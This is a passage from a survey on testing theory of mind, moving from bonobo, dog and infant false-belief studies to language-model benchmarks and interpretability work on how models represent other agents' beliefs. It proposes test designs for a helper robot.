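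A more recent study, *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025), avoids that difference. It tested three male bonobos. Each watched someone hide food under one of three cups while a human partner sat behind a barrier. The barrier had a window in half of the critical trials and was solid in the rest. After the barrier was removed, the partner behaved the same way in both conditions: he looked over the cups, wondered aloud where the food was and waited ten seconds. If he then found the food, the bonobo got it.

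Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed sooner and more often when the barrier had been solid, and the odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. One bonobo also pointed more with an ignorant partner present than with nobody there, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the food. Because only three bonobos were tested, the results show that some bonobos can do this, but not how common the ability is.

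Townrow and Krupenye conclude that bonobos can represent another's ignorance. Royka and Santos (2025) disagree in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*. They imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window, near the key to the prisoner's chains. The prisoner would point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo may expect a partner who saw the food to find it, and may point in other cases because it has no expectation about what the partner will do.

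Townrow and Krupenye argued against a related explanation, that bonobos point by default and stop only when they notice that the partner knows where the food is. They noted that the bonobos seldom pointed in practice trials. But the partner had seen the food in those trials, so this explanation predicts little pointing too.

Royka and Santos propose testing whether bonobos have specific expectations about an ignorant partner. For example, a bonobo might expect the partner to look for information, or be surprised if he chose correctly among 50 hiding places on his first try.

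### The behaviour-rule objection

A more general objection applies to all of these studies. In the cup example, it goes as follows:

1. The robot can't observe Ana's belief. It can observe only cues, such as whether she was in the room and facing the table when the cups moved.
2. To give Ana a false belief, the experimenter has to change those cues, for example by sending her out of the room before the swap.
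3. If the robot can infer her belief from the cues and her next action from her belief, a rule could go straight from the cues to the action: "People reach for the place where an object was when they last faced it."
4. That rule predicts the same behaviour from Ana in every case where the robot would have used the same cues to infer her belief.
5. Success in those cases therefore can't establish that the robot represents her belief.

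An infant or ape might infer a belief f(c) from cues c, then use that belief to predict the action g(f(c)). A rule that goes directly from cues to actions, h(c) = g(f(c)), always gives the same prediction, so more trials of the same kind can't show which method the subject uses.

The objection does not show that infants or apes use such rules, and the rules become less plausible as the situations multiply. Suppose someone can miss a move in five ways, such as leaving, turning away or sitting in the dark, and the subject can respond in four ways, such as helping or pointing. The subject would need 20 separate rules to cover every combination. A subject that represents "she has not seen it" needs only nine links, five from the cues to that state and four from the state to the responses. If the subject handles a new combination correctly without practice, it is more likely to be representing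 that state than following separate rules. But it could still be representing only what Ana has seen, not what she believes.

### Testing with a barrier the subject has tried

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which the subject tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike except for their colour. One pair is see-through and the other is opaque. The subject then sees someone else wearing one of the pairs. Nothing about that person's appearance or behaviour shows whether they can see, so the subject has to use its own experience with the goggles to tell.

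*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reviews versions of this test. In one, 18-month-olds tried on either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one they could see through. When an adult wearing a blindfold then turned towards a toy, infants who had tried the trick blindfold were more likely to follow the adult's gaze.

The results for apes are mostly positive. Chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid that they knew blocked the experimenter's view, but in another task their experience with masks made no difference to whether they followed the wearer's gaze. In a 2019 study, Kano and colleagues gave two groups of apes experience with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was see-through for one group and opaque for the other. Both groups then watched the same video of a man standing behind the barrier while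 someone moved an object. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque were more likely to look where the man would search if he had not seen the move.

Both groups saw the same video, so a rule based only on what the video shows can't explain the difference between them. Kano's team used anticipatory looking, the measure that Kampis and colleagues used in their failed replication with toddlers. But Kampis and colleagues caution that their result does not invalidate positive results from other populations.

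Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs across two tasks. In the first, 32 dogs learned that one of two coloured tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. To check that they remembered, the experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises, and 23 dogs went first to the tunnel that let them see her. She then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket on the dogs' side, with the screens no longer visible to the dogs. They spent no more time looking towards that bucket when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque. In the second task, the dogs did not prefer to steal a treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

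Other studies have found that dogs respond to whether a person's eyes are open, which way the person is facing and whether a visible barrier is in the way. Together, the results fit the idea that dogs rely on visible cues. They could also mean that dogs understand seeing but do not apply their own experience to people.

The barrier test does not exclude every behaviour rule. A subject might learn from its own experience only that the barrier is opaque, then apply a rule it already had, that people don't respond to events on the other side of opaque objects. Lonardo and colleagues reply that the subject must at least learn that the barrier blocks the view of someone in a particular position. They still consider this kind of test the best tool available for separating the two explanations. Passing it makes a rule based on the person's visible behaviour a much less likely explanation, but a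 subject could pass by working out what someone can see, without representing what they believe.

### Which designs to adapt

The safest starting point is the moved-object task, measured by which action the agent chooses. This task has been used with children the longest, and a choice is easier to interpret than a brief look. Anticipatory looking is the riskiest of these designs to copy, because even adults do not always look where they expect someone to go.

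The task needs three hiding places so that a false belief and ignorance predict different choices. The object should move once while the other person is watching. Suppose the block starts under the right cup and moves to the left cup while Ana watches. After she leaves, it moves to the middle cup. The table shows how often the agent would expect her to lift each cup.

| The agent's assumption about Ana | Left | Middle | Right |
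|---|---|---|---|
| She acts on her belief | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| She goes where she last saw the block | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| She goes where the block is now | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| She goes where the block started | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| She missed the last move, so she picks a wrong cup | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| She missed the last move, so she picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The tester should vary the role of each cup and include trials in which Ana stays for the last move, when the correct prediction is the middle cup. The tester should also check first that the agent can predict her choice when nothing has moved. Without that check, a failure would be as hard to interpret as the failure in Copenhagen and Budapest.

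The bonobo design is a good second test for an agent that can communicate. The partner behaves identically in both conditions after the barrier is removed, and the test measures what the agent does to help. A pass is evidence that the agent responds to what its partner has seen, but not that it represents ignorance or a false belief.

Only the first two rows of the table contain the same prediction, and the best way to distinguish them is with a barrier that the agent has tried for itself. The tester would keep Ana in the room, behind the barrier, during the last move. An agent that knows the barrier is see-through should expect her to lift the middle cup, and one that knows it is solid should expect her to lift the left. This test is easier to control with a machine than with an ape because the tester can ensure the machine has never watched anyone else use the barrier.

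## Testing whether an agent acts on another's belief

Unlike an infant or an ape, an agent built on a language model can read the Sally-Anne story and answer a question about it. This makes the test easy to run, but a correct answer is weak evidence that a robot running the same model would help someone with a false belief.

### What a written story can show

The test story may have been in the model's training data. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that this data may include the psychology papers, and that many studies of language models reused the papers' wording or changed it only slightly. *ToMBench* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, when prompted with the Sally-Anne scenario, produced test items that closely matched the original.

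New stories only partly solve the problem. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns of "training away", in which developers train a model on the items used to test it, so the model appears to have gained the ability. The paper recommends testing openly available models, because a saved copy can't change after researchers publish the test.

Small changes to the story also made an earlier model fail tasks it had reportedly passed, even though the principle of the tasks stayed the same (Ullman, 2023, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*). One kind of change made a container transparent, so the character could see inside. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows its contents. *Understanding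 Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. Some of the failures therefore came from missing what transparency implies rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes. Claude got full marks on ten of them when it reasoned before answering, and averaged 70% on the same ten with reasoning turned off. But it scored zero on the other four either way, and GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini got at most half marks on each.

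In one of the four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. If the flower is on top of the suitcase, Adu will see it on returning. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The answer looks like a memorised pattern, but de Haan and colleagues argue that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. The answer key is also debatable, since a person might go to the chest out of habit before noticing the flower.

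A robot in the room would have the flower on camera, so it would not need to picture anything. But it would have to work out unprompted that Adu's belief matters, and then act accordingly.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is reporting another agent's belief when asked, from functional theory of mind, which is acting correctly because of that belief. They point out that when a person can predict what Sally will do, we assume the person will use that prediction when deciding how to act. Language models do this less consistently, so testing one ability doesn't show whether a model has the other.

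Their literal measure compares a partner's real actions with the agent's predictions, for example as a percentage of errors. The functional measure is regret, the reward the agent loses by not responding to its partner in the best way. Over T steps, it is

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and r*ₜ is the reward that the best possible policy would earn against the same partner.

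One example was rock, paper, scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, against an opponent that made the same move in all 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 points per round, barely better than the 1 point expected from choosing at random. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. A simple learning program that kept a table of results had a regret of 0.08.

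The newer Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when Riemer and colleagues told it what the opponent was about to play, so poor prediction was not the main problem. By contrast, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 64% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the separation between predicting a move and responding well to it the "knowing-doing gap".

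All of these models are now old, and the game doesn't involve a false belief. A player can beat an opponent who always plays rock by repeating whatever won last time. Riemer and colleagues accept this solution because they define functional theory of mind by what the agent achieves rather than how it does so. Low regret therefore isn't enough to show that an agent acted *because of* another's belief. A tester also needs conditions in which simpler rules choose the wrong action.

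### A test with a helper robot

Animal researchers have designed conditions of this kind. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from studies of children and animals, and shows how to turn one of the animal tasks into a simple grid world for AI agents. In the original 2001 task, a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for hidden food. In one condition, the dominant chimpanzee sees where the food is first put but doesn't see it being moved later. In the matched control, it sees both.

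A helper robot can face the same contrast without a competitor. Suppose Ana keeps her keys and her gloves in the left of three identical closed boxes. In practice trials, she comes for the keys four times out of five and for the gloves the rest of the time. In each test trial, the robot watches someone move the keys to the middle box. Ana then walks to the left box and tugs at its stuck lid. The robot can either open the left box for her or bring her the keys, but not both.

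If Ana thinks the keys are still in the left box, there is an 80% chance that she has come for them, so the robot should bring her the keys. If she knows they have moved, she is almost certainly after the gloves, so the robot should open the left box. Her behaviour at the box is the same in both cases. The robot must be limited to one action, because if it could do both, it would never need to consider what she believes.

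The tester varies whether Ana sees the move, and whether someone then tells her, within the robot's hearing, where the keys are. On the other trials, the speaker says something irrelevant of about the same length, so that talking alone is not a cue. Three policies make different predictions:

- A belief tracker works out where Ana thinks the keys are.
- A reality-only rule brings the keys whenever Ana goes to a box that doesn't contain them.
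- An absence rule brings the keys only if Ana was out of the room when they moved.

| Ana during the move | Told where the keys are? | Belief tracker | Reality-only rule | Absence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | No | Opens left box | Brings keys | Opens left box |
| Watching | Yes | Opens left box | Brings keys | Opens left box |
| Out of the room | No | Brings keys | Brings keys | Brings keys |
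| Out of the room | Yes | Opens left box | Brings keys | Brings keys |
| In the room, facing away | No | Brings keys | Brings keys | Opens left box |

The standard false-belief trial, in which Ana is out of the room and nobody tells her what happened, does not separate the three policies. It is still necessary because it detects a robot that always opens the left box. The trials in which Ana watches detect the reality-only rule. Detecting the absence rule requires the trials in which she is away but is told what happened, or is in the room but facing away.

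An average would hide these differences. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, the absence rule and a robot that always opened the left box would both score 60%. The tester should therefore report each row separately.

A robot could still pass every row by following the rule "bring Ana the keys unless she has seen or heard where they went", which tracks whether she is informed rather than what she believes. A test can separate the two by having someone mistakenly tell Ana, while she is away, that the keys are now in the right-hand box. When she then tugs at that box, a robot that treats anyone who has been told as informed will open it for her, while a belief tracker will bring her the keys. A more detailed rule about the last thing she saw or heard would still pass. This is the behaviour-rule objection again, and the best check on it is a barrier that the robot has tried for itself.

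The test also needs a control in which Ana says aloud what she wants. A robot that fails this control has a problem with listening, moving or helping, so its other failures are weak evidence about whether it tracks beliefs. The tester can ask the robot where Ana thinks the keys are and compare its answers with its actions, which gives a fair measure of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The questions should use the same scenes but separate trials, because being asked could prompt the robot to consider Ana's belief before it acts.

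### Household tasks with private information

EnactToM, a benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, uses the same tasks to measure whether agents can report another agent's belief and whether they act on it. In each of its 300 tasks, a team of language-model agents, usually two or three, must arrange objects in a simulated house. Some agents can't enter certain rooms, each can send only a few messages, and each has private information, such as which cabinet a picture frame belongs on. Half of the tasks also give agents private goals.

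The benchmark uses an operator, K, to specify what agents need to know. K_a(φ) means that agent a knows fact φ, because it has observed φ or received a message about it. The operator can be nested, so K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows φ. If b opens a fridge in a room that a can't enter, the message "the fridge is open" is enough to make K_a(φ) true, but K_a(K_b(φ)) also requires a to learn that b knows. The benchmark has 112 tasks with one layer of K, 79 with two and 109 with three. K represents knowledge of facts, so a task can require an agent to recognise a partner's ignorance without anyone having a false belief.

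An agent could fail a task because it can't find or carry an object, rather than because it misjudges what another agent believes. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first run each task with every agent's private information shared with all of them, and reject the task if the agents still fail. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

A team succeeds if the objects end up in the right places. At the end, each agent also answers questions derived from the K operators, such as what another agent would report about whether a cabinet is open. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on each measure, for the standard tasks and a harder set.

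| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, reporting | Hard, acting | Hard, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Mean | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

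(For the models with an asterisk, some attempts are missing and count as failures.)

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, while the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. This compares a strict measure of acting with a lenient measure of reporting. If reporting also has to succeed in all three attempts, the average falls to 16.4%. The zeros are also unsurprising, because a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000 if all the tasks were equally hard for it. The single-attempt scores, 5.2% for acting and 45.0% for reporting, are a better comparison and still show a large gap.

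### How much of the gap comes from choosing hard tasks

There is no such gap on the standard tasks. The two averages are almost equal, four of the seven models scored higher on acting than on reporting, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. The claim that models can say what their partners know but can't use it therefore depends on the hard tasks, which Juneja and colleagues designed so that models would fail them.

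The coding agent that writes the tasks sees examples from earlier rounds. Models had failed 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% of those for the hard set. The benchmark also normally accepts a new task only if a target model fails it when information is private but succeeds when everything is revealed.

Testing a model only on tasks it has already failed can by itself create a gap between its scores for acting and reporting. Suppose a model completes 20% of tasks and correctly answers the belief questions on 20%, and the two results are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the tasks the model failed to complete, and the model fails them again, it will score 0% for acting but still 20% for reporting, because the tasks were selected only by whether the model completed them.

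This can't be the whole explanation. The Gemini models' failures did not guide the choice of examples, yet their scores for acting fell from about 40% to about 5%, so the hard tasks are harder. But the average score for reporting rose from 19% to 45%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two sets. The belief questions on the hard tasks were apparently easier, possibly because less changes in the house when agents accomplish little, leaving less to keep track of.

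The questions may also reveal too much of the answer. For example, an agent asked to predict what a partner would report about "cabinet 31 is open" mainly has to choose between true, false and unknown. On a task with one such question, a random guess would be right a third of the time.

The published percentages appear to come from 40 tasks in each set, not 150, because every score that counts whole tasks is a multiple of 2.5%. If a model completes none of 40 tasks in all three attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 7%. Differences of 10 or 15 points between acting and reporting on the standard tasks are also uncertain.

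Juneja and colleagues also read 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in how agents handled one another's knowledge. In one convincing example, an agent knew which cabinet the picture frame belonged on but worked on other things for 15 turns before telling anyone. By then, a partner had guessed wrong, and the team had no time to fix it. In eight other cases, an agent did something useful but never told the partner who needed to know. Failing to tell a partner can't cause a failure by itself, because success depends only on the positions and states of objects. In one of these cases, an agent opened the fridge as required and told nobody, but the team was also still looking for a bottle near the end.

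Another experiment supports their interpretation more directly. When the private information could include instructions about whom to tell and what to say, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so deciding what to communicate is part of the difficulty. But this decision requires agents to plan with few messages and little time as well as track what partners know, and a question at the end of the episode wouldn't test that planning.

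EnactToM is good evidence that these models coordinated unreliably when information was private, but weak evidence about the size of the gap between reporting another agent's belief and acting on it. A fairer comparison would use new tasks chosen without regard to whether models had failed them, and belief questions about the facts each action depends on. The project website of Juneja and colleagues lists no results for newer models.

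### Mental states in MindPower and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*MindPower* has 590 scenes. In some, a person has a false belief about where something is, and in the others, the model must infer an unstated goal and help with it. The model watches a video and writes down its perceptions, its own and the person's beliefs, its desires and intentions, its decision, and a list of actions such as "open (fridge)".

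GPT-4o scored 2.91% on the actions, and 0.82% when it had to give the decision and actions without writing out the earlier steps. A model the researchers trained on the benchmark scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4o on both decisions and actions, but people did best. The very low scores may partly reflect the format, since several lists of actions could help equally well. The training also rewarded overlap with the annotators' lists, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the annotators would write.

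In the false-belief scenes, the person comes back and searches. A robot could help by giving the object's location to anyone who is searching, which is close to the reality-only rule. MindPower would be a stronger test if it included matched scenes in which the person already knows the object has moved but is looking for something else.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark covers goals, rational action and the use of tools, but not beliefs. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) used it to compare 11-month-old infants with three neural networks on animations of shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Nothing in the animations limits what the shapes can see, so no shape has a false belief.

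In one task, a shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which then swap places. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object than when it went to the original one. They also looked longer when a shape that had always taken efficient paths made a needless detour. On the other four tasks, their looking times did not differ significantly.

The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest prediction error in any frame. None of the networks expected the shape to follow its goal object to the new place, and one expected it to return to the old location. The detour surprised all three networks more than it surprised the infants. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks lacked key parts of infants' understanding of agents.

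The overall comparison between the networks and the infants is less clear. Across the six tasks, the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. A dummy model that was never surprised came closer, at 0.14, partly because the infants' own preferences were weak on most tasks. Matching infants closely is therefore not a sufficient goal for a machine.

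A model that passed this benchmark could infer from Ana's movements that she wants something in the left box, which is one of the abilities the helper robot needs. Passing would not show that the model can tell whether she is wrong about what the box contains. The newest models appear to have no published results on MindPower or the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

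## Reading another agent's belief from a model's internal activity

According to the behaviour-rule objection, a robot that brings Ana her keys at the right moments may be following a rule that links cues directly to actions. A tester with access to the robot's network can look for an intermediate representation of where Ana thinks the keys are.

A probe should be able to read this record of Ana's belief, and the record should vary independently of where the keys really are. If the tester edits the record without changing what the robot sees, the robot should act as if Ana had a different belief. The edit should affect every response that depends on her belief, such as predicting where she will look and warning her. If the robot instead used a separate rule for each response, there would be no shared record, so a single edit would not change them all.

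### Decoding two points of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such records in the language model Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as one about what the pitcher contains, and trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that copy information between words. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether the character, here Noor, would think it was true.

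Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's view of it no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Across the four combinations of story and statement, neither the truth of the statement nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her view on its own, so the accurate probes must have used information that combined the two.

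Zhu and colleagues next shifted the heads' activity in various directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Change to the activity | Mistral, true | Mistral, false | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true | DeepSeek, false | DeepSeek, both |
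|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character thinks so" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character thinks so, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing along the last direction doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs. In DeepSeek, it raised the score on false beliefs but lowered the score on true ones, and the share of stories with both answers right hardly changed. The push had mostly made DeepSeek more likely to give the answer that fits a false belief. Pushing along the direction for the character's view alone did almost nothing in either model, so the experiment is weak evidence that a separate record of that view controls the answers. The direction found with belief questions also raised Mistral's accuracy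 at predicting what a misinformed character would do, from 30% to 40%.

These records can also be fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that representations of other characters' beliefs shifted when irrelevant parts of the prompt changed, while the representation of the true state stayed stable. A tester should therefore train a probe on some wordings and test it on others. Running the probe on the input alone also helps, because *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that input embeddings were enough to predict labels that other researchers had derived from models' hidden activity.

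### How a model looks up a belief

Probes can find a belief without showing how the model arrived at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process using short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one that successive layers update. Attention lets a later token t copy information from an earlier token s, with a weight proportional to

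exp(q · k / √d)

where q is a "query" computed from token t, k is a "key" computed from token s, and d is the length of each. The better the query matches the key, the more information token t copies. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses this matching as follows:

1. It numbers everything by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
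2. It binds the numbers together. At the token "beer", it stores "first character, first object" as an address, next to "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies "first character, first object" to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the model retrieves "first drink".
4. "First drink" now serves as a second pointer, which retrieves the word "beer".

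Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object". This matches neither address, and the correct answer is "unknown".

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model labels that sentence and copies the label to the tokens that follow. At those tokens, it uses the label to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about Carla. This information is probably her number, although Prakash and colleagues could not establish that. The model can then use what Carla did to answer the question about Bob and the cup, and its answer becomes "coffee".

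The main evidence comes from copying activity between two stories. In one test, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink, and the correct answer to another story with different drinks was "tea", its first. The researchers copied the last token's activity from the model's run on the other story into its run on the original. When they copied it at a late layer, the model answered "tea", so this activity already carried the word. When they copied it at an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. The activity at that layer must therefore have carried "first drink" and not a particular word. Memorised answers would not easily explain this result.

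The table shows where copying had the predicted effect in Llama-3-70B, the main model.

| Tokens whose activity was copied | Layers | What the activity appears to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects | 20–34 | Their numbers |
| Drinks | 33–38 | The address and the drink's number |
| Last token | 34–52 | The number of the correct drink |
| Last token | After 56 | The word itself |
| Sentence about who can observe whom | 10–23 | The label for that sentence |
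| Question and answer tokens | After 31 | Information about the observed character |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens had little effect, but copying both worked. This fits the account, because changing only one copy of the label would stop it from matching the other. Each test used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results.

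However, the main stories contain no false beliefs, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows its contents or doesn't. When the characters can't observe each other, a record of who filled which container would be enough to answer the questions. Prakash and colleagues found similar steps in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, a set of stories that includes false beliefs, but the information was in different parts of the model's activity, and they call this evidence preliminary. When they added a third character, none of the three models could reliably identify who had seen what.

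### Where belief separates from fact

Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026) directly compared a character's belief with the facts. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The researchers searched for a small part of the model's activity (a subspace) that controlled its answer. Copying this part from a text about another colour should change the answer to that colour.

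In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. Steele and colleagues call it a value slot because it carries a colour without marking it as believed or real.

The researchers found the distinction between belief and reality in the models' activity at the question, in what they call routers. Without intervention, the models usually completed "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers then copied in the belief router from a text about a different object, which might be green. The answer changed in every case to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to green. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality. Neither router had much effect in the other direction. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 during normal operation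 cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly classified whether the colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause. But that information was not part of the slot that controlled the answer, so a probe alone would have identified the wrong location.

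The routing account mostly extends the lookback account. Steele and colleagues describe two ways to fill the slot. The text can state the belief, or the model can infer it from what the character saw. They think the model uses the lookback in the second case. In their stories for that case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. In both accounts, the model retrieves the believed value when the question arrives, so a tester who probes only before the question could miss it.

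In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on stated beliefs had most of its usual effect on inferred beliefs, and vice versa. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the model records only what a character last saw, since a stated belief doesn't depend on the character seeing anything. But the subspace also encodes real colours, so the overlap may show only that the model represents any colour it is about to report in the same place.

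The two accounts do not clearly conflict, but nobody has established how they fit together. The router may be one of the lookback's pointers. Steele and colleagues say testing this would require changing how queries match keys, which they did not do. One of their controls failed in the Qwen models, where copying the belief router sometimes disrupted answers that were already about belief.

The router may not be specific to beliefs either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with outdated photographs and Python variables. A photograph of a food truck still shows the old location after the truck moves. Similarly, a copied Python list keeps its old values when the original changes, whereas a second name for the same list gives the new values.

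In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads mattered in all three cases. The researchers then took the average difference in the heads' activity between outdated and current photographs and added it during belief questions. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than the difference taken from belief stories did. The difference taken from code had about 75% of the effect. Transfer was weaker from belief to code. On code questions, the belief difference had only 36% of the effect of the code difference.

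A general mechanism could still help a robot predict what Ana will do, since the robot needs to register that her information is out of date. But a signal that information is out of date does not identify whose information it is or, with three cups, which cup Ana has in mind. Sahin and colleagues used only two candidate answers per story. They say important next steps are to test three or more candidates and to give different characters different beliefs.

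### When an agent acts against its own belief

Juneja and colleagues found a gap between reporting and acting on their harder household tasks. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside a model. They studied an agent's beliefs about its own situation, not anyone else's. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, received a grid as text and moved through it, collecting a key to open a door on the way to a goal. The text showed the whole grid, so nothing was hidden.

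The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the results into a belief state. To estimate how much the agent "valued" each state, they fitted a model to its past choices. The belief–action gap is then

(highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the action taken)

with both averages taken over the decoded belief. If moving up has an expected value of 2.0 and the agent moves left, which has a value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

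Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. These gaps are amounts of estimated value, not how often the agent acted against its belief, and the study gives no overall rate for that. The value estimates are rough because the fitted model predicted only 45% of the agent's actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may come from misjudging what the agent was trying to do.

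The clearest examples do not depend on those estimates. In three decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They chose these cases from a small set of failures, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often. The question may also have brought out information that the agent had not used in its decision.

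Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent. Adding a sentence that recommended its second choice usually changed the action it favoured at that point. Pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with another action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. An edit may therefore fail because it is a poor edit, so failure does not prove that the agent ignores the information.

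### From stories to a robot that watches people

Nearly all this evidence comes from text. A writer can state that Carol saw Anna but not Ben, whereas a robot has to work this out from where people stand, which way they face and what blocks their view. A robot policy may inherit a mechanism for tracking beliefs from its pretrained language model, but that mechanism is useful only if it gets the right information from the camera.

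The closest existing experiment appears to be in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025). The paper applies linear probes to the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes in video and text, and finds that the probes can decode beliefs when the model processes clips of characters moving between rooms. But the model does not act. There appears to be no published experiment that changes an embodied agent's record of another agent's belief and measures the effect on the embodied agent's behavior.

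Such an experiment could use the three cups and two observers, Ana and Ben. In the first trial, the block starts in the middle and moves to the left while both watch. Ana leaves, and the block returns to the middle in front of Ben. The second trial is the same, except that the block moves to the right before Ana leaves. Both trials end with the block in the middle. Ben knows this, but Ana believes the block is on the left in the first trial and on the right in the second.

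The tester would use a probe to find activity that distinguishes the two trials, then copy it from the second trial into the first as the robot decides what to do. If this activity is a record of Ana's belief, the robot should expect her to lift the right cup, but still expect Ben to lift the middle one and reach for the middle one itself. If its expectation about Ben and its own reach change too, the tester has probably edited something shared, such as a value slot. If nothing changes, the activity may carry only the information that Ana's belief is out of date, which is the same in both trials. The robot may also have looked back at earlier camera frames and restored the original record.

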